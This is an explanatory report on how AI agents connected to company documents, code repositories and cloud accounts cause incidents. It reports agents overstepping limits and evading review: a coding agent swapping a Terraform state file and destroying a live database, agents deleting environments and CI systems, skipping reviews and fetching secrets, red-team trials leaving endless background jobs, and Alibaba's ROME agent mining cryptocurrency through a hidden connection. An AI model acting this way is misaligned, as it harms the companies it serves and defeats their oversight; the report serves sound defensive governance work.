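The video John describes is a comic sketch of this problem. A fictional employee called Brenda asks Copilot for help with her goals and learns from a restructuring file that her job ends in February. Bargury told John that Zenity had seen many cases in which agents revealed material information to employees who should not have had it, though he gave no details.

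A real case like Brenda's would be an internally caused incident. The sharing mistake was made before the agent was connected, and the store's settings allowed Brenda to open the file. But nobody meant her to read it, and she would not have read it without the agent's search.

### Restricted text in front of a wider audience

An agent can also expose text from a file that its user is allowed to open, because document stores generally attach permissions to files, not to the words in them. Suppose a personnel manager asks an agent to draft an update for a team of forty. The agent reads several files, including the salary review, uses a line from the review in the update, and saves the update in the team's folder. The new file takes its permissions from that folder, so all forty people can now read the line, even though the store has enforced every permission correctly.

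The manager could catch the mistake by reading the draft if the agent waits for approval before saving or sending anything. Meta's agent did not wait, so any confidential text in its answer would have reached the whole internal forum.

Sharing an agent can also expose files to colleagues who aren't allowed to open them. Nudge Security, which sells software for tracking the AI tools and online services that staff use, published data from its customers' systems in November 2026. It found that agents often run on the OAuth grant or access key of the employee who built them, or on a connection that a team shares, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody’s watching how they use it*. An agent that a sales manager builds in the customer database can reach whatever the manager can reach. If the manager lets the whole team use it, a junior colleague might ask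 an innocent question and get an answer drawn from files that only the manager may open.

Companies may have many such agents to check. Among the organisations in Nudge's data with at least one agent, the median number of agents was seven, and about 44% of the organisations had more than ten. More than half had agents on at least two platforms, each with its own way of setting permissions.

A single desktop agent can also reach a lot of company data. In 2026, DTEX, which sells software for monitoring insider risk, tested Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. DTEX's *Detecting Claude Cowork Insider Threat Activity* reports that the agent could reach SharePoint, OneDrive (Microsoft's personal file storage), Outlook email, Salesforce customer records and any file the user could open on the computer. In the Salesforce test, it used the user's signed-in browser session, so it did not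 have to log in. The research involved no software flaw, and CyberScoop's *Your AI agent could become your biggest insider threat* treats the result as a problem of governance and visibility.

DTEX designed its tests to simulate insider misuse, so they show what the agent could reach but not how often such an agent exposes data by accident. Still, a single mistake by an agent that can read customer records and write emails could expose those records to the wrong person.

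### The Copilot email fault

Companies can try to keep an agent away from certain documents even when its user is allowed to open them. Data loss prevention (DLP) software identifies sensitive material by its label or contents and blocks uses that company policy forbids. Microsoft offers a DLP policy that stops Copilot from processing any email or document labelled confidential. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes a test of the policy with a labelled email about a fictitious "Project Bunny". Copilot Chat reported that it had found a reference to the project but did not disclose the email's contents.

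In early 2026 the policy failed for two email folders, Sent Items and Drafts. Customers first reported the problem on 21 January. In an advisory dated 3 February, Microsoft blamed a code error that let Copilot pick up items labelled confidential in those folders. A fix was reaching customers by 10 February. Office365ITPros wanted Microsoft to explain whether the error had always existed or had arrived with a later change, and pointed out that Sent Items seems an easy folder to test.

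On the public evidence, the fault does not meet the working definition of an internally caused AI incident. It meets two parts of the definition, because no attacker took part and a company that switches on Copilot for its staff is running its own agent, even if the faulty code is Microsoft's. But there is no clear harm to confidentiality, because Copilot returned the affected messages to the same user who had written them. A Microsoft spokesperson said the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see", according to ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*.

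The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026) refers to privacy breaches, which implies that Copilot caused harm simply by processing text the company had barred it from processing. The working definition is narrower, and under it the fault is better described as a near miss. It may still have been an incident under the American statutory definition for customers whose security policies prohibited the processing. If an employee pasted one of Copilot's summaries into a message to people who should not have seen it, that employee's company had an internally caused incident.

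### Connections that the controls miss

A policy that blocks Copilot from processing files with a sensitivity label, even when it works, does not block other companies' assistants. In May 2026 Microsoft asked Copilot, ChatGPT Enterprise, Gemini Enterprise and Claude Enterprise to summarise the same SharePoint files. None could read a file that the user had no permission to open. When the policy applied to a labelled file, Copilot did not process it, but the other three did.

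Microsoft stands to gain from this comparison, and a rule written for Copilot unsurprisingly did not restrict its competitors. But a company may wrongly assume that the policy blocks every AI tool its staff use from reading its confidential files. Encryption gave more, but not complete, protection in the same tests. ChatGPT and Gemini did not decrypt encrypted files through their connectors, but Claude produced a preview of the contents in one test.

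DLP tools that monitor employees' computers or the company network have a different limitation: they miss data sent directly between outside servers. When an employee clicks "Allow", the file store's servers can start sending data straight to the AI provider's servers. This traffic never crosses the company network, so according to Nudge, neither DLP tools nor gateways built to inspect AI traffic detect it. Nudge found at least one Anthropic integration in 74% of the organisations it monitors and at least one OpenAI integration in 67%. Most were OAuth grants of this kind, and the integrations most often connected to Google Workspace, which includes Gmail and Google Drive.

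Nudge's customers pay for this sort of monitoring, so they may not be typical. But its data records actual connections, which makes it better evidence on this point than a survey of managers who may not know what their staff have connected.

### Mistakes that synchronise

An agent with permission to change files can also damage the store itself. Services such as OneDrive and Google Drive can keep a copy of a shared folder on each member's computer and copy every change to the others. Suppose an employee asks an agent to free up space on a laptop, and the agent deletes a shared folder of old project files, mistaking them for spare local copies. The synchronisation software then deletes the folder from the server and from everyone else's computer, so those copies cannot serve as backups.

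An agent that deletes five files a second can delete 3,000 in ten minutes, quite possibly before any colleague notices. Mailboxes often synchronise between devices in the same way. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, has already deleted email in bulk from one user's inbox.

Many document stores keep deleted files in a recycle bin for a set period, a form of soft delete. A bad bulk edit can be harder to reverse than a deletion because nothing seems to be missing. Suppose an agent standardises the date format in a folder of spreadsheets but swaps the day and month in some dates, so that 4 March becomes 3 April. Every file still opens normally. If nobody notices for two weeks, colleagues will have added work to the faulty files. Restoring the old versions would correct the dates but discard that work, so somebody would have to combine the versions by hand.

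Reorganising files can also expose them. In many stores, a file inherits the permissions of its folder, so an agent that moves a private folder into a shared one may give the whole department access to the private files.

### Access that outlasts the task

An employee might connect an agent to a mailbox to prepare for a single meeting and forget about it. According to Nudge, OAuth grants like this one stay in place until someone revokes them, often long after the employee has stopped using the tool. In a 2026 survey by Delinea, which sells software for managing access, 42% of IT and security leaders said their organisations had no automatic way to remove an AI tool's access when a session ended. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* (2026) adds that some organisations wait for an audit to remove access and others rely on employees to disconnect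 their tools.

An unused access grant does no harm by itself, but attackers can steal and use it. In 2025 attackers stole OAuth tokens that companies had granted to Drift, an AI chat tool, and used them to take data from hundreds of Salesforce systems. Without an attacker, the danger comes mainly from agents that keep running. Suppose an agent emails a weekly summary of a project folder to the project's members. Two of them move to other departments, and the folder later fills with documents about a legal dispute. Unless somebody removes them from the mailing list, the agent will send them a summary of the dispute every week.

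When an employee changes jobs within the company, the effect on their agent's access depends on the credentials it uses. If the store checks the employee's current permissions at every request, the agent loses access to a folder when the employee does. This check doesn't help if nobody removes the employee's old permissions, which can build up over years. An agent that uses a separate key or a team's shared connection may also keep its access after its creator changes jobs.

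Some connectors copy files into the AI provider's own index to make searches faster. According to Microsoft, ChatGPT Enterprise and Gemini Enterprise apply the permissions from the last synchronisation when they use these connectors. An employee who lost access to a folder this morning might still get answers from it this afternoon.

### The six-agency guidance

In May 2026 six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint guidance, Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. Among its examples of overly broad permissions are a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. Its main recommendations on privilege are to:

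- limit each agent to the resources, operations and period of time that its task requires;
- give each agent its own identity, with its own keys or certificates;
- replace long-lived keys with credentials that expire when the job is complete, and issue credentials for high-impact actions only at the moment of need;
- check authorisation at every request, not just when the agent starts;
- prevent agents from changing their own privileges;
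- require human approval where an error would be costly, such as the deletion of critical records, and let the system's designers or operators decide which actions need it.

Credentials that expire would prevent most leftover access. Human approval would stop many bulk deletions, as long as the approver can see how many files the agent would delete and who else uses them. A separate identity would let a company give a shared agent fewer permissions than the manager who built it has.

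A read-only token that expires after ten minutes still gives the agent access to all 200,000 files in the earlier example if it carries the employee's full permissions. To protect over-shared files, the company has to either restrict where the agent can search or fix the sharing settings.

The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would rule out connecting an agent to most work mailboxes, because they contain something sensitive. Until security practices mature, the agencies want organisations to prioritise resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency.

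### What narrow permissions cost

Many companies will find it too restrictive to limit an agent to a few chosen folders. People use a document agent largely to find material they didn't know existed, and nobody can list in advance every folder where it might be. If the agent can search only three familiar folders, it saves staff little work over opening those folders themselves.

Companies plan to tighten an agent's permissions later but rarely do, because "no one wants to disrupt the workflow that made it useful", says Raghu Nandakumara of the security firm Illumio in Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*. In a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, only a quarter named explicit permissions as one of their two main controls for AI, the lowest share for any option. Research commissioned by Delinea found that 90% of organisations press their security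 teams to loosen identity controls for AI, according to Biometric Update's *Pressure to adopt AI has led to critical security gaps for enterprises*. Illumio and Delinea both sell security products, but the pressure they describe is plausible because companies benefit immediately from giving an agent broad permissions and may never be harmed by it.

The objection is much stronger for reading than for writing. An agent can search widely without being able to delete files or send messages, and approving each email with one click is very little trouble for an employee.

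The more precisely a company can exclude the wrong files from what an agent can read, the less legitimate access employees lose. Correcting the permissions on the 2,000 over-shared files would remove only access the employee wasn't supposed to have, but somebody has to find those files first. Blocking whole sites is quicker. Microsoft's Restricted Content Discovery, for example, hides a SharePoint site from Copilot and other agents with a single setting. But if the 2,000 files are on sites that hold 20,000 files in total, the block also hides 18,000 files that the employee may properly use. Even with the setting on, all four assistants in Microsoft's May tests could still find a file on a hidden site if the user had recently worked with that file.

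Microsoft also offers a weekly check for over-sharing. By default it covers a company's 100 most active SharePoint sites, according to Minasyan. Forgotten files are more likely to be on less active sites. Administrators can run the check on those too, and would do well to start with sites that hold personnel or legal files, even if few people visit them.

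## What can go wrong when an agent is connected to a code repository?

A code repository stores a program's files and a record of every change that developers have committed, or saved to that record. A branch is a separate line of commits, which lets a developer work on a new feature without disturbing the main version. In a review, a colleague reads a proposed change (a "pull request" on GitHub, the most widely used code host) before anyone merges it into the main branch. A deployment pipeline automatically tests the code and installs it on live servers.

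An agent can delete or expose code much as it can documents. Write access to a repository can also give an agent control over live systems, because the files may contain keys to those systems and the deployment pipeline may install whatever the agent writes.

### From code to live systems

A program needs a key to use a database or an online service, and the quickest way to supply one is to paste it into a file. Anyone who can read the file can then use the key, and so can an agent, as happened at PocketOS.

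GitGuardian, which sells software for finding exposed keys, counted 28.65 million new keys, passwords and other secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than the year before. It found that companies' internal repositories, the ones staff connect to agents, are about six times as likely as public ones to contain secrets. When GitGuardian retested secrets that had been valid in 2022, more than 64% still worked in January 2026. Even an agent with read-only access to a repository might therefore find a working key to a live database in a forgotten settings file.

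Agents may also add to the number of secrets leaked in code. GitGuardian found secrets in 3.2% of commits made with the help of Claude Code, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. The agent may not have caused the difference. People who use it may build more software that needs keys, and GitGuardian points out that developers still decide what to accept. Connecting an agent to other systems can also leave keys in files. GitGuardian found 24,008 secrets in settings files for MCP, a common standard for such connections, and confirmed that 2,117 were valid. Popular setup guides often tell users to put keys there.

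An agent without a key of its own can still act through a pipeline that has one. In *An AI Agent Deleted Our CI System* (2026), an engineer at HelixML, which sells software for running agents, describes giving Claude Code direct access to live servers while his plane waited to take off. By the time he got online in the air, the agent had deleted the system that builds and tests the company's code. He spent half the flight rebuilding it and asked colleagues to send him secrets over WhatsApp, which left more copies of the company's keys where they didn't belong.

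HelixML then gave its agent access to the repository instead of the servers. When a live disk was almost full, the agent proposed a one-line change to increase the disk's size from 8 to 20 gigabytes. The engineer merged the change, and the pipeline enlarged the disk within a few minutes. This is much safer than direct access, because a person sees each change before it takes effect and the repository keeps a record of it. But the agent's change still altered a live system, and a harmful change could have done the same if the engineer had missed it. He spends about ten seconds reviewing a one-line change, and he plans to let the simplest ones merge automatically once the agent has proved reliable.

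A pipeline may also run an agent's code before anyone merges it, since testing code usually means running it. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* lists the pipeline's own configuration among the things an agent with full developer permissions can change. Suppose an agent adds a step to empty the test database before each test, but names the live database by mistake. If the pipeline has the key to the live database, it could delete the data there while the change is still waiting for review.

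As a safeguard against this, pipelines don't run on code from GitHub's own coding agent by default until a person approves them. Since March 2026, administrators have been able to turn this approval off, according to GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026). Skipping approval avoids a delay in getting test results, but GitHub warns that pipelines may have access to tokens and secrets.

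### The DataTalks.Club deletion

Many companies also describe their servers, networks and databases in code. Terraform, a tool made by HashiCorp, reads this code and creates, changes or deletes cloud resources to match it. To do so, it needs a state file, which HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State* describes as a mapping between the code and real objects, such as databases. If the state file is missing, Terraform has no record of existing resources and plans to build everything from scratch. The command "terraform destroy" deletes everything listed in the state file.

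Alexey Grigorev lost a live database this way in February 2026. According to Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he founded DataTalks.Club, whose courses have taught more than 100,000 people, and knows Terraform well enough to teach it. He published his own account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, as alexeyondata.

Grigorev was using Claude Code to move another website to AWS, Amazon's cloud service. He put the site in the same Terraform setup as the DataTalks.Club course platform, which saved perhaps $5 to $10 a month. The agent advised him to keep the two separate, but he overruled it. He had also recently changed computers and left the state file on the old one. When the agent ran Terraform at about 10 pm on 26 February, Terraform began building a second copy of infrastructure that was already running. Grigorev saw a long list of new resources and stopped the run, but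 Terraform had already created some duplicates.

Grigorev told the agent to find the duplicates and delete only those. While it worked, he copied the Terraform folder from his old computer, including the state file, and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked the folder and, without Grigorev noticing, replaced the current state file with the old one. It then told him that it could not finish the deletion with its current method and would run "terraform destroy" instead, because this would be "cleaner and simpler". Grigorev did not intervene, because Terraform had created the duplicates and it seemed logical to let Terraform remove them.

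The command would probably have been safe with the newer state file, which recorded what Terraform had just created. The old file listed the live course platform, so Terraform deleted the platform's database, network and servers, along with two and a half years of students' homework and projects. Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. That mistake led to the duplicates, but Grigorev would only have had to clean them up if the agent had not swapped the files.

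Terraform normally shows what it will destroy and waits for someone to type "yes". Grigorev's timeline includes an "auto-approve" command, which skips this confirmation. If he had seen the production database in a list of deletions, he would have had a good chance to stop.

The nightly backups disappeared along with the database. When a customer deletes a database, according to AWS's *Deleting a DB instance*, AWS also deletes its automated backups in the same region unless the customer chooses to keep them, but it keeps snapshots the customer made by hand. AWS turns on deletion protection by default for databases created on its website. Grigorev managed his through Terraform and enabled the protection only after the incident.

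Around midnight he upgraded to a support plan that added about 10% to his cloud costs. AWS staff found a snapshot that he could not see and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone contained 1,943,200 rows. AWS tells customers that recovery "might be possible" for up to six days after a deletion, so his quick call for help mattered, but it did not guarantee recovery. PocketOS depended on its provider in the same way.

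Grigorev calls the incident his own fault because he delegated commands he should have checked. He now reviews every plan and runs every destructive command himself. He has also made backups outside Terraform's control, and an automatic process restores a copy of the database every night to check that it works.

He also moved the state file to shared online storage, which HashiCorp recommends for teams. This would have prevented the duplicates that made the clean-up necessary. But it does not make "terraform destroy" any safer, because a shared state file still lists the live database. The separate setup that the agent had recommended would have been a better defence, because the new website would have had its own state file, which would not have listed the course platform.

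### The Kiro dispute at Amazon

Grigorev accepted the blame, but Amazon and some of its employees disagreed about what caused an AWS outage in December 2025. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that a customer-facing system had been disrupted for 13 hours after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to it. According to four people familiar with the matter, Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment". According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the agent had the same permissions as its operator, and the engineers did not need the second approval that Amazon would normally require.

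Amazon replied in a public post that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It described the event as extremely limited, affecting only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend, in one of 39 regions, and said no customers had contacted it about the event. Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that, by default, Kiro asks for authorisation before every action.

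The newspaper's sources described a second outage involving another Amazon coding tool. In its post, Amazon called the claim that this outage affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

The two explanations of the December outage are largely compatible, because the permissions allowed Kiro to delete the environment and Kiro's choice led to the deletion. Amazon accepts that an AI tool was involved, though it calls this a coincidence, and it doesn't deny in its post that Kiro chose to delete the environment.

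But each account implies a different remedy. If an ordinary access error caused the outage, whoever set up the engineer's role is to blame, and Amazon should correct that role and check the others. If the agent's judgment was at fault too, Amazon would also need to give agents fewer permissions than engineers have, or require a person to approve destructive changes. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable" because engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervention. This puts some of the blame on the engineers and on the managers who allowed it.

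Amazon argues that the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or manual action. That is true, but an engineer who could delete a live environment would rarely choose to do so as a repair. If agents choose drastic repairs more often, giving them the same excessive permission is more dangerous. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to blame the permissions. The Financial Times relied on unnamed sources.

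After the outage, Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems. The Decoder considers this hard to reconcile with the claim of user error, but companies often add safeguards after human mistakes, and peer review makes sense whether the user or the agent was at fault. Bonner (2026), in *AI Agents in Production*, published by the AI security firm HiddenLayer, calls the distinction between user error and agent error "largely academic" if agents get the access of human engineers without equivalent controls. The distinction still matters in practice, because a company that accepts "user error" as the whole explanation may fix a single role and leave its other agents with their operators' full permissions.

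The outage counts as internally caused under either account, because the working definition doesn't require the agent to be solely at fault.

A similar dispute followed in March 2026, when Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in a week, one of which kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites Financial Times reporting that an internal document first named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but that someone removed the reference before a meeting about the problem. Amazon replied that only one incident involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. As at Meta, a person made the harmful change, so restricting the agent's permissions would not have prevented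 it, though review by a second engineer might have.

### Quieter damage

Agents can also harm a repository without taking any service offline. The version-tracking program git normally rejects an upload if the shared branch contains commits that the sender doesn't have. A "force push" overrides this check and replaces the shared branch with the sender's version. Suppose a colleague uploads commits while an agent is working on the same branch. Git rejects the agent's upload, and the agent retries with a force push. The colleague's commits disappear from the branch, and anyone who has built on them may have to resolve conflicts. If someone notices the loss, the team can usually restore the commits from a computer that still has them.

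Work that hasn't been committed is easier to lose permanently, because git generally can't restore it. To start from a clean copy, an agent may run a command that returns every file to the last commit, which erases any edits an employee has made since then. Employees can avoid most of this risk by committing their work before they start an agent.

HelmGuard, an AI security firm, found other kinds of damage when it began to monitor its own agents. *Cyber security*, an opinion article for the broadcaster LBC by the firm's chief technology officer, Miller, reports that the agents had changed colleagues' code, skipped required reviews and brought in outside software that the company had not approved. One agent also tried to fetch secrets from live systems, a near miss because HelmGuard's defences blocked it.

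Miller writes that all of this happened 50 to 100 steps into a task. An employee who checks only the finished work could easily miss it. But he uses the story to argue that companies should use AI to monitor AI, and he doesn't say how many agents or tasks were involved. His account is therefore evidence that these things happen, but not of how often.

Outside software needs particular care because it runs with the permissions of the program that includes it. *AI Agents Gone Rogue*, a list of incidents kept by the access-control vendor Oso, describes a customer of the hosting service Vercel who found unknown code in a team project. An agent had made up a repository ID, which matched a public repository, and deployed the code there without checking who wrote it. The code was harmless, but if it had been malicious, the company's own agent could have given an attacker a way in.

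### What the protections leave open

A protected branch is the standard defence against rewritten history. GitHub's *About protected branches* explains that, by default, a protection rule blocks force pushes and deletion of the branch but exempts administrators. An agent using an administrator's login can therefore override the rule, and may also be able to skip a required review. The rule covers only the branches that somebody has chosen to protect, and it can't prevent the loss of uncommitted work on an employee's computer.

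Mandatory review is more useful against changes to colleagues' code and unapproved packages. It also means that a person checks an agent's proposal before it reaches a pipeline that deploys from the main branch. But the reviewer has to notice the problem, and one new package is easy to miss in a change of 2,000 lines. An approval can also remain valid after the code changes, unless the company turns on a setting that cancels it. Without that setting, an agent that keeps working after the review could add code that nobody has read.

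Giving an agent its own account makes its work easier to trace but can weaken code review. GitHub doesn't let people approve their own pull requests, but if the agent is the author, the employee who asked for the change might be able to approve it. GitHub doesn't allow this for its own cloud agent, which also can't run git commands directly, upload to more than one branch or merge its own changes. An agent that runs on an employee's computer with the employee's login has none of these limits unless somebody adds them.

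Separate deployment credentials protect live systems even if the agent has full access to the repository. The company keeps the keys to live systems in the deployment pipeline and removes them from employees' computers and the code. GitHub's *Deployments and environments* explains how to withhold those keys from a pipeline job until a designated reviewer approves it, and how to stop people from approving their own deployments. This could have prevented the DataTalks.Club deletion, because an agent on Grigorev's laptop would not have had a key that could delete the database. Protected branches and code review would not have helped, since the agent ran Terraform directly.

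The arrangement still has gaps. By default, administrators can bypass the approval. GitHub offers required reviewers for private repositories only on its most expensive type of plan. If a company runs the pipeline on its own machines, jobs lack the usual isolation from one another, so one job may be able to reach another's secrets. If the reviewer approves a harmful change, the pipeline will deploy it with the correct key.

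Secret scanning reduces the number of keys an agent can find. GitHub's version, push protection, blocks an upload when it detects a key. GitHub's *What is push protection?* explains that the repository-wide setting is off by default and that anyone with write access can bypass a block by giving a reason. An agent with write access may be able to bypass a block too. If it gives the reason "It's used in tests", GitHub records the alert as already closed, so a security team that looks only at open alerts won't see it. Companies can restrict who may bypass a block.

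Push protection doesn't remove keys that are already in the repository, and it doesn't check local files that nobody uploads. Deleting an old key from the current version of a file still leaves it in the repository's history, so the company has to revoke the key to stop it from working.

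## How does an agent exhaust money, computing power or service capacity?

An agent can harm a company without deleting or exposing anything, because every step it takes uses something that the company pays for or that other people need. Four kinds of resource can run out:

- Model usage fees: the AI provider charges for the text that the model reads and writes. Without a spending cap, the bill grows until the agent stops.
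- Cloud computing: an agent with cloud credentials can rent servers and storage, which keep costing money after the agent has finished.
- Shared API quotas: an online service may accept only a certain number of requests a day from each customer. If an agent uses up the company's allowance by eleven in the morning, the invoicing program that relies on the same service stops too, even though nobody has received a larger bill.
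- Capacity of internal services: the company's own databases and mail servers can handle only so many requests and store only so much data. An agent that floods one of them slows down everybody else's work.

### What a loop costs

Model providers charge by the token, a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word. These tokens are unrelated to the access tokens that carry an agent's permissions. At every step, the harness sends the model its entire working text, called the context, so the company pays for the same opening instructions each time.

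Suppose the context starts at *c* tokens, each step adds *k* tokens, and the agent takes *n* steps. The model reads *c* tokens at the first step, *c* + *k* at the second, and *c* + (*n* − 1)*k* at the last. The numbers from 0 to *n* − 1 add up to *n*(*n* − 1)/2, so the total is:

input tokens = *nc* + *kn*(*n* − 1)/2

An agent that starts with 20,000 tokens of context and adds 2,000 per step processes 167.6 million tokens over 400 steps, of which 8 million come from the starting context and 159.6 million from the accumulated text. At an illustrative price of $3 per million tokens, this costs about $503. Twenty copies running in parallel would cost about $10,000.

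Long runs are disproportionately expensive because the second term grows with the square of the number of steps. If the same agent stopped after 100 steps, a quarter of the full run, it would read 11.9 million tokens and cost about $36, which is about 7% of the full run's cost.

These numbers are plausible for office software work. *TraceLab* (2026) analysed 4,265 real sessions with Claude and Codex coding agents and found that each tool-using step added about 1,750 tokens on average. The sessions averaged roughly 80 steps, so a run of 400 steps is long. The median session cost $0.61, but the mean was $9.70, and the most expensive 1% cost $178 or more each.

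Providers reduce the cost of re-reading by caching: they store text the model has already processed and charge about a tenth of the normal price to read it again. For one Claude model, *TraceLab* lists $3.75 per million tokens to store new text and $0.30 to re-read it. At those rates, the input for the 400-step run costs about $53 instead of $503.

The cost still rises faster than the number of steps. exe.dev, which makes a coding agent, examined an ordinary session that cost $12.93. Cached reads made up half the cost by the time the context reached 27,500 tokens, and 87% by the end. Caches also expire. The Claude prices in *TraceLab* are for a cache that lasts five minutes, so an agent that checks a slow job every ten minutes may have to store its whole context again each time. With 800,000 tokens of context, each check would then cost about $3 instead of 24 cents.

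The formula stops applying when the context reaches the model's maximum length. Many harnesses then replace most of the context with a summary and continue. *Beyond Token Savings* (2026) points out that this limits the cost of each step but not the total. Suppose an agent gets stuck on a Friday evening and takes two steps a minute for 60 hours, while its context repeatedly grows from 20,000 to 200,000 tokens and shrinks again. It would read about 790 million tokens, costing roughly $2,400 without caching or $300 with it. A single stuck agent is therefore unlikely to ruin a company. Very large bills usually come from many copies of an agent, a much more expensive model, or rented servers.

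### Why an agent keeps spending

If an employee asks an agent to make a test pass and the test cannot pass, the model may keep making tool requests to try new fixes indefinitely.

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money*, measured this kind of waste by running eight models four times on each of 500 software problems. Token use on the same problem varied by up to 30 times between runs, but a model's most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as its cheapest. Accuracy peaked at intermediate cost, and the expensive runs contained many more repeated views and edits of the same files.

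Every model failed on 100 of the problems, and the models generally used more tokens on these than on the problems that all of them solved. The increase was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 but about 2 million for Kimi-K2. Bai and colleagues think this is probably because models can't reliably recognise an impossible task and stop. An employee who unknowingly asks for something impossible, such as a repair to a system the agent has no permission to change, may therefore spend more than one who asks for something difficult. The study's models are older than the best now available, so the size of the effect may have changed.

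Asking an agent to estimate its token use beforehand doesn't help much. The models in the study consistently underestimated how many tokens they would use, and the correlation between their estimates and actual use was at most 0.39.

Simple attempts to save tokens can also increase costs. *The AI Era's Lines of Code* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing 38.4% of the text returned by tools raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent took extra steps to find the missing information again.

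### Retries and agents that start agents

Software often repeats a failed request automatically, because many failures last only a moment. Trouble starts when several layers of software do this independently. Suppose an agent's request for customer records passes through four layers, each of which makes up to three attempts:

1. The model asks for the records and, after an error, asks again.
2. For each of those requests, the harness calls the connector up to three times.
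3. For each of those calls, the connector tries the records service up to three times.
4. For each of those attempts, the records service queries the database up to three times.

If four layers of software each try three times and every query fails, the database receives 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 calls for what the employee sees as one request. Amazon Builders' Library's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* describes five layers with three tries each, which produce 243 calls, and Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* describes three layers with four attempts each, which produce 64. If the database was failing because it was overloaded, the retries can keep it from recovering.

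Amazon's engineers generally retry failed requests at only one layer. They also give each program an allowance of retries, after which it can retry only at a fixed, slow rate. Google advises against repeating a request that can never succeed, such as one in the wrong format. Agents make this advice harder to follow because the model receives the error message after the ordinary software has stopped retrying, and the model may then send the same request in slightly different words. If the connector limits retries per request, it would count the reworded request as new and restart the count from zero.

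Repeating a request can also duplicate its effect. The Amazon article warns that a request may have taken effect even if the reply never arrived. If an agent asks for a server, receives no reply and asks again, the company may rent two servers.

Some harnesses let an agent start other agents to work on parts of a task. This can save money, because a helper begins with a short context and returns only its result. But if helpers can start their own helpers, the number of agents can grow quickly. If the first agent starts three helpers, each of those starts three more, and each of those starts another three, there are 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 agents. At the uncached price above, 40 agents taking 400 steps each would cost about $20,000.

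### Servers and jobs left running

In May 2026 an agent told to scan DN42, a network that hobbyists run, ran up a $6,531.30 bill on AWS. Its operator had given it a deadline and full access to an AWS account. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), which summarises an account by the network engineer Lan Tian, the agent rented five servers with 48 virtual processors each, along with other services, then repeatedly reapplied its setup template, which duplicated everything. The operator noticed a day later, when AWS charged the card. AWS eventually reduced the bill to $1,894. People in the DN42 community estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job.

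This was a hobby project, and few employers would knowingly give an agent an unrestricted cloud account and a deadline. But a developer's ordinary cloud credentials may allow similar spending. A cap on model fees would not have helped, because the charges were for servers.

Smaller jobs can also outlast the conversation that started them. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, describe a test in which twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make six agents misbehave. The agents ran on OpenClaw, each on its own virtual machine, with email, a chat service and unrestricted use of the command line. In one set of trials, a researcher who did not own the agents made four attempts to trap them in a loop:

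- Asked to watch its files until nothing changed, an agent waited about three minutes and stopped, which was sensible.
- Asked to write the time into a file and also watch that file, the agent started two background scripts that would run for ever, and announced that the setup was complete.
- Asked to compare notes, two agents talked for about six minutes. One of them mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself, but it eventually ended the conversation.
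- Told to reply to each other's messages with a thought and a question, the two agents continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. One also set up a scheduled job to check for new messages indefinitely.

The nine-day conversation cost little, since even at $15 per million tokens, 60,000 tokens come to 90 cents. The agents were following an instruction with no end point, so the trial is better evidence of a missing stopping condition than of runaway spending. The background scripts matter more for offices, because any employee might ask an agent to "keep an eye on this folder", and closing the chat window would not stop the scripts.

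In another trial, a researcher sent an agent more than ten emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes each, until the mail server stopped working. The agents had also agreed to record every exchange with her, in files that grew with each one, and did not tell their owner how much storage this used. The emails were an attack, so this was not an internally caused incident, but an agent could similarly fill a disk by saving every version of a large report.

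Shapira and colleagues set out to find weaknesses, not to estimate how often they occur. Their agents had fewer restrictions than a careful employer would impose and took instructions from people other than their owners. But the agents rarely started work on their own, and their scheduled jobs often failed to run, so the test may understate what a more reliable agent would leave behind.

### Alibaba's ROME agent

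*Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by the Chinese technology company Alibaba on its ROME model, describes an agent that used computing power for a purpose nobody had given it. This happened while the model was being trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many actions and learns from the ones that earn a reward. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged attempts to reach internal systems from the training servers, along with traffic from them that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

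The team first treated this as an ordinary security incident, perhaps a faulty network setting or an intruder. But the alerts kept returning, so the researchers compared the alert times with the training records and found that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. In one episode, the agent had opened a hidden connection from an Alibaba server to an outside address. It had also diverted graphics processors, the expensive chips used for training, to mining. Neither the connection nor the mining was part of the agent's tasks or needed to complete them.

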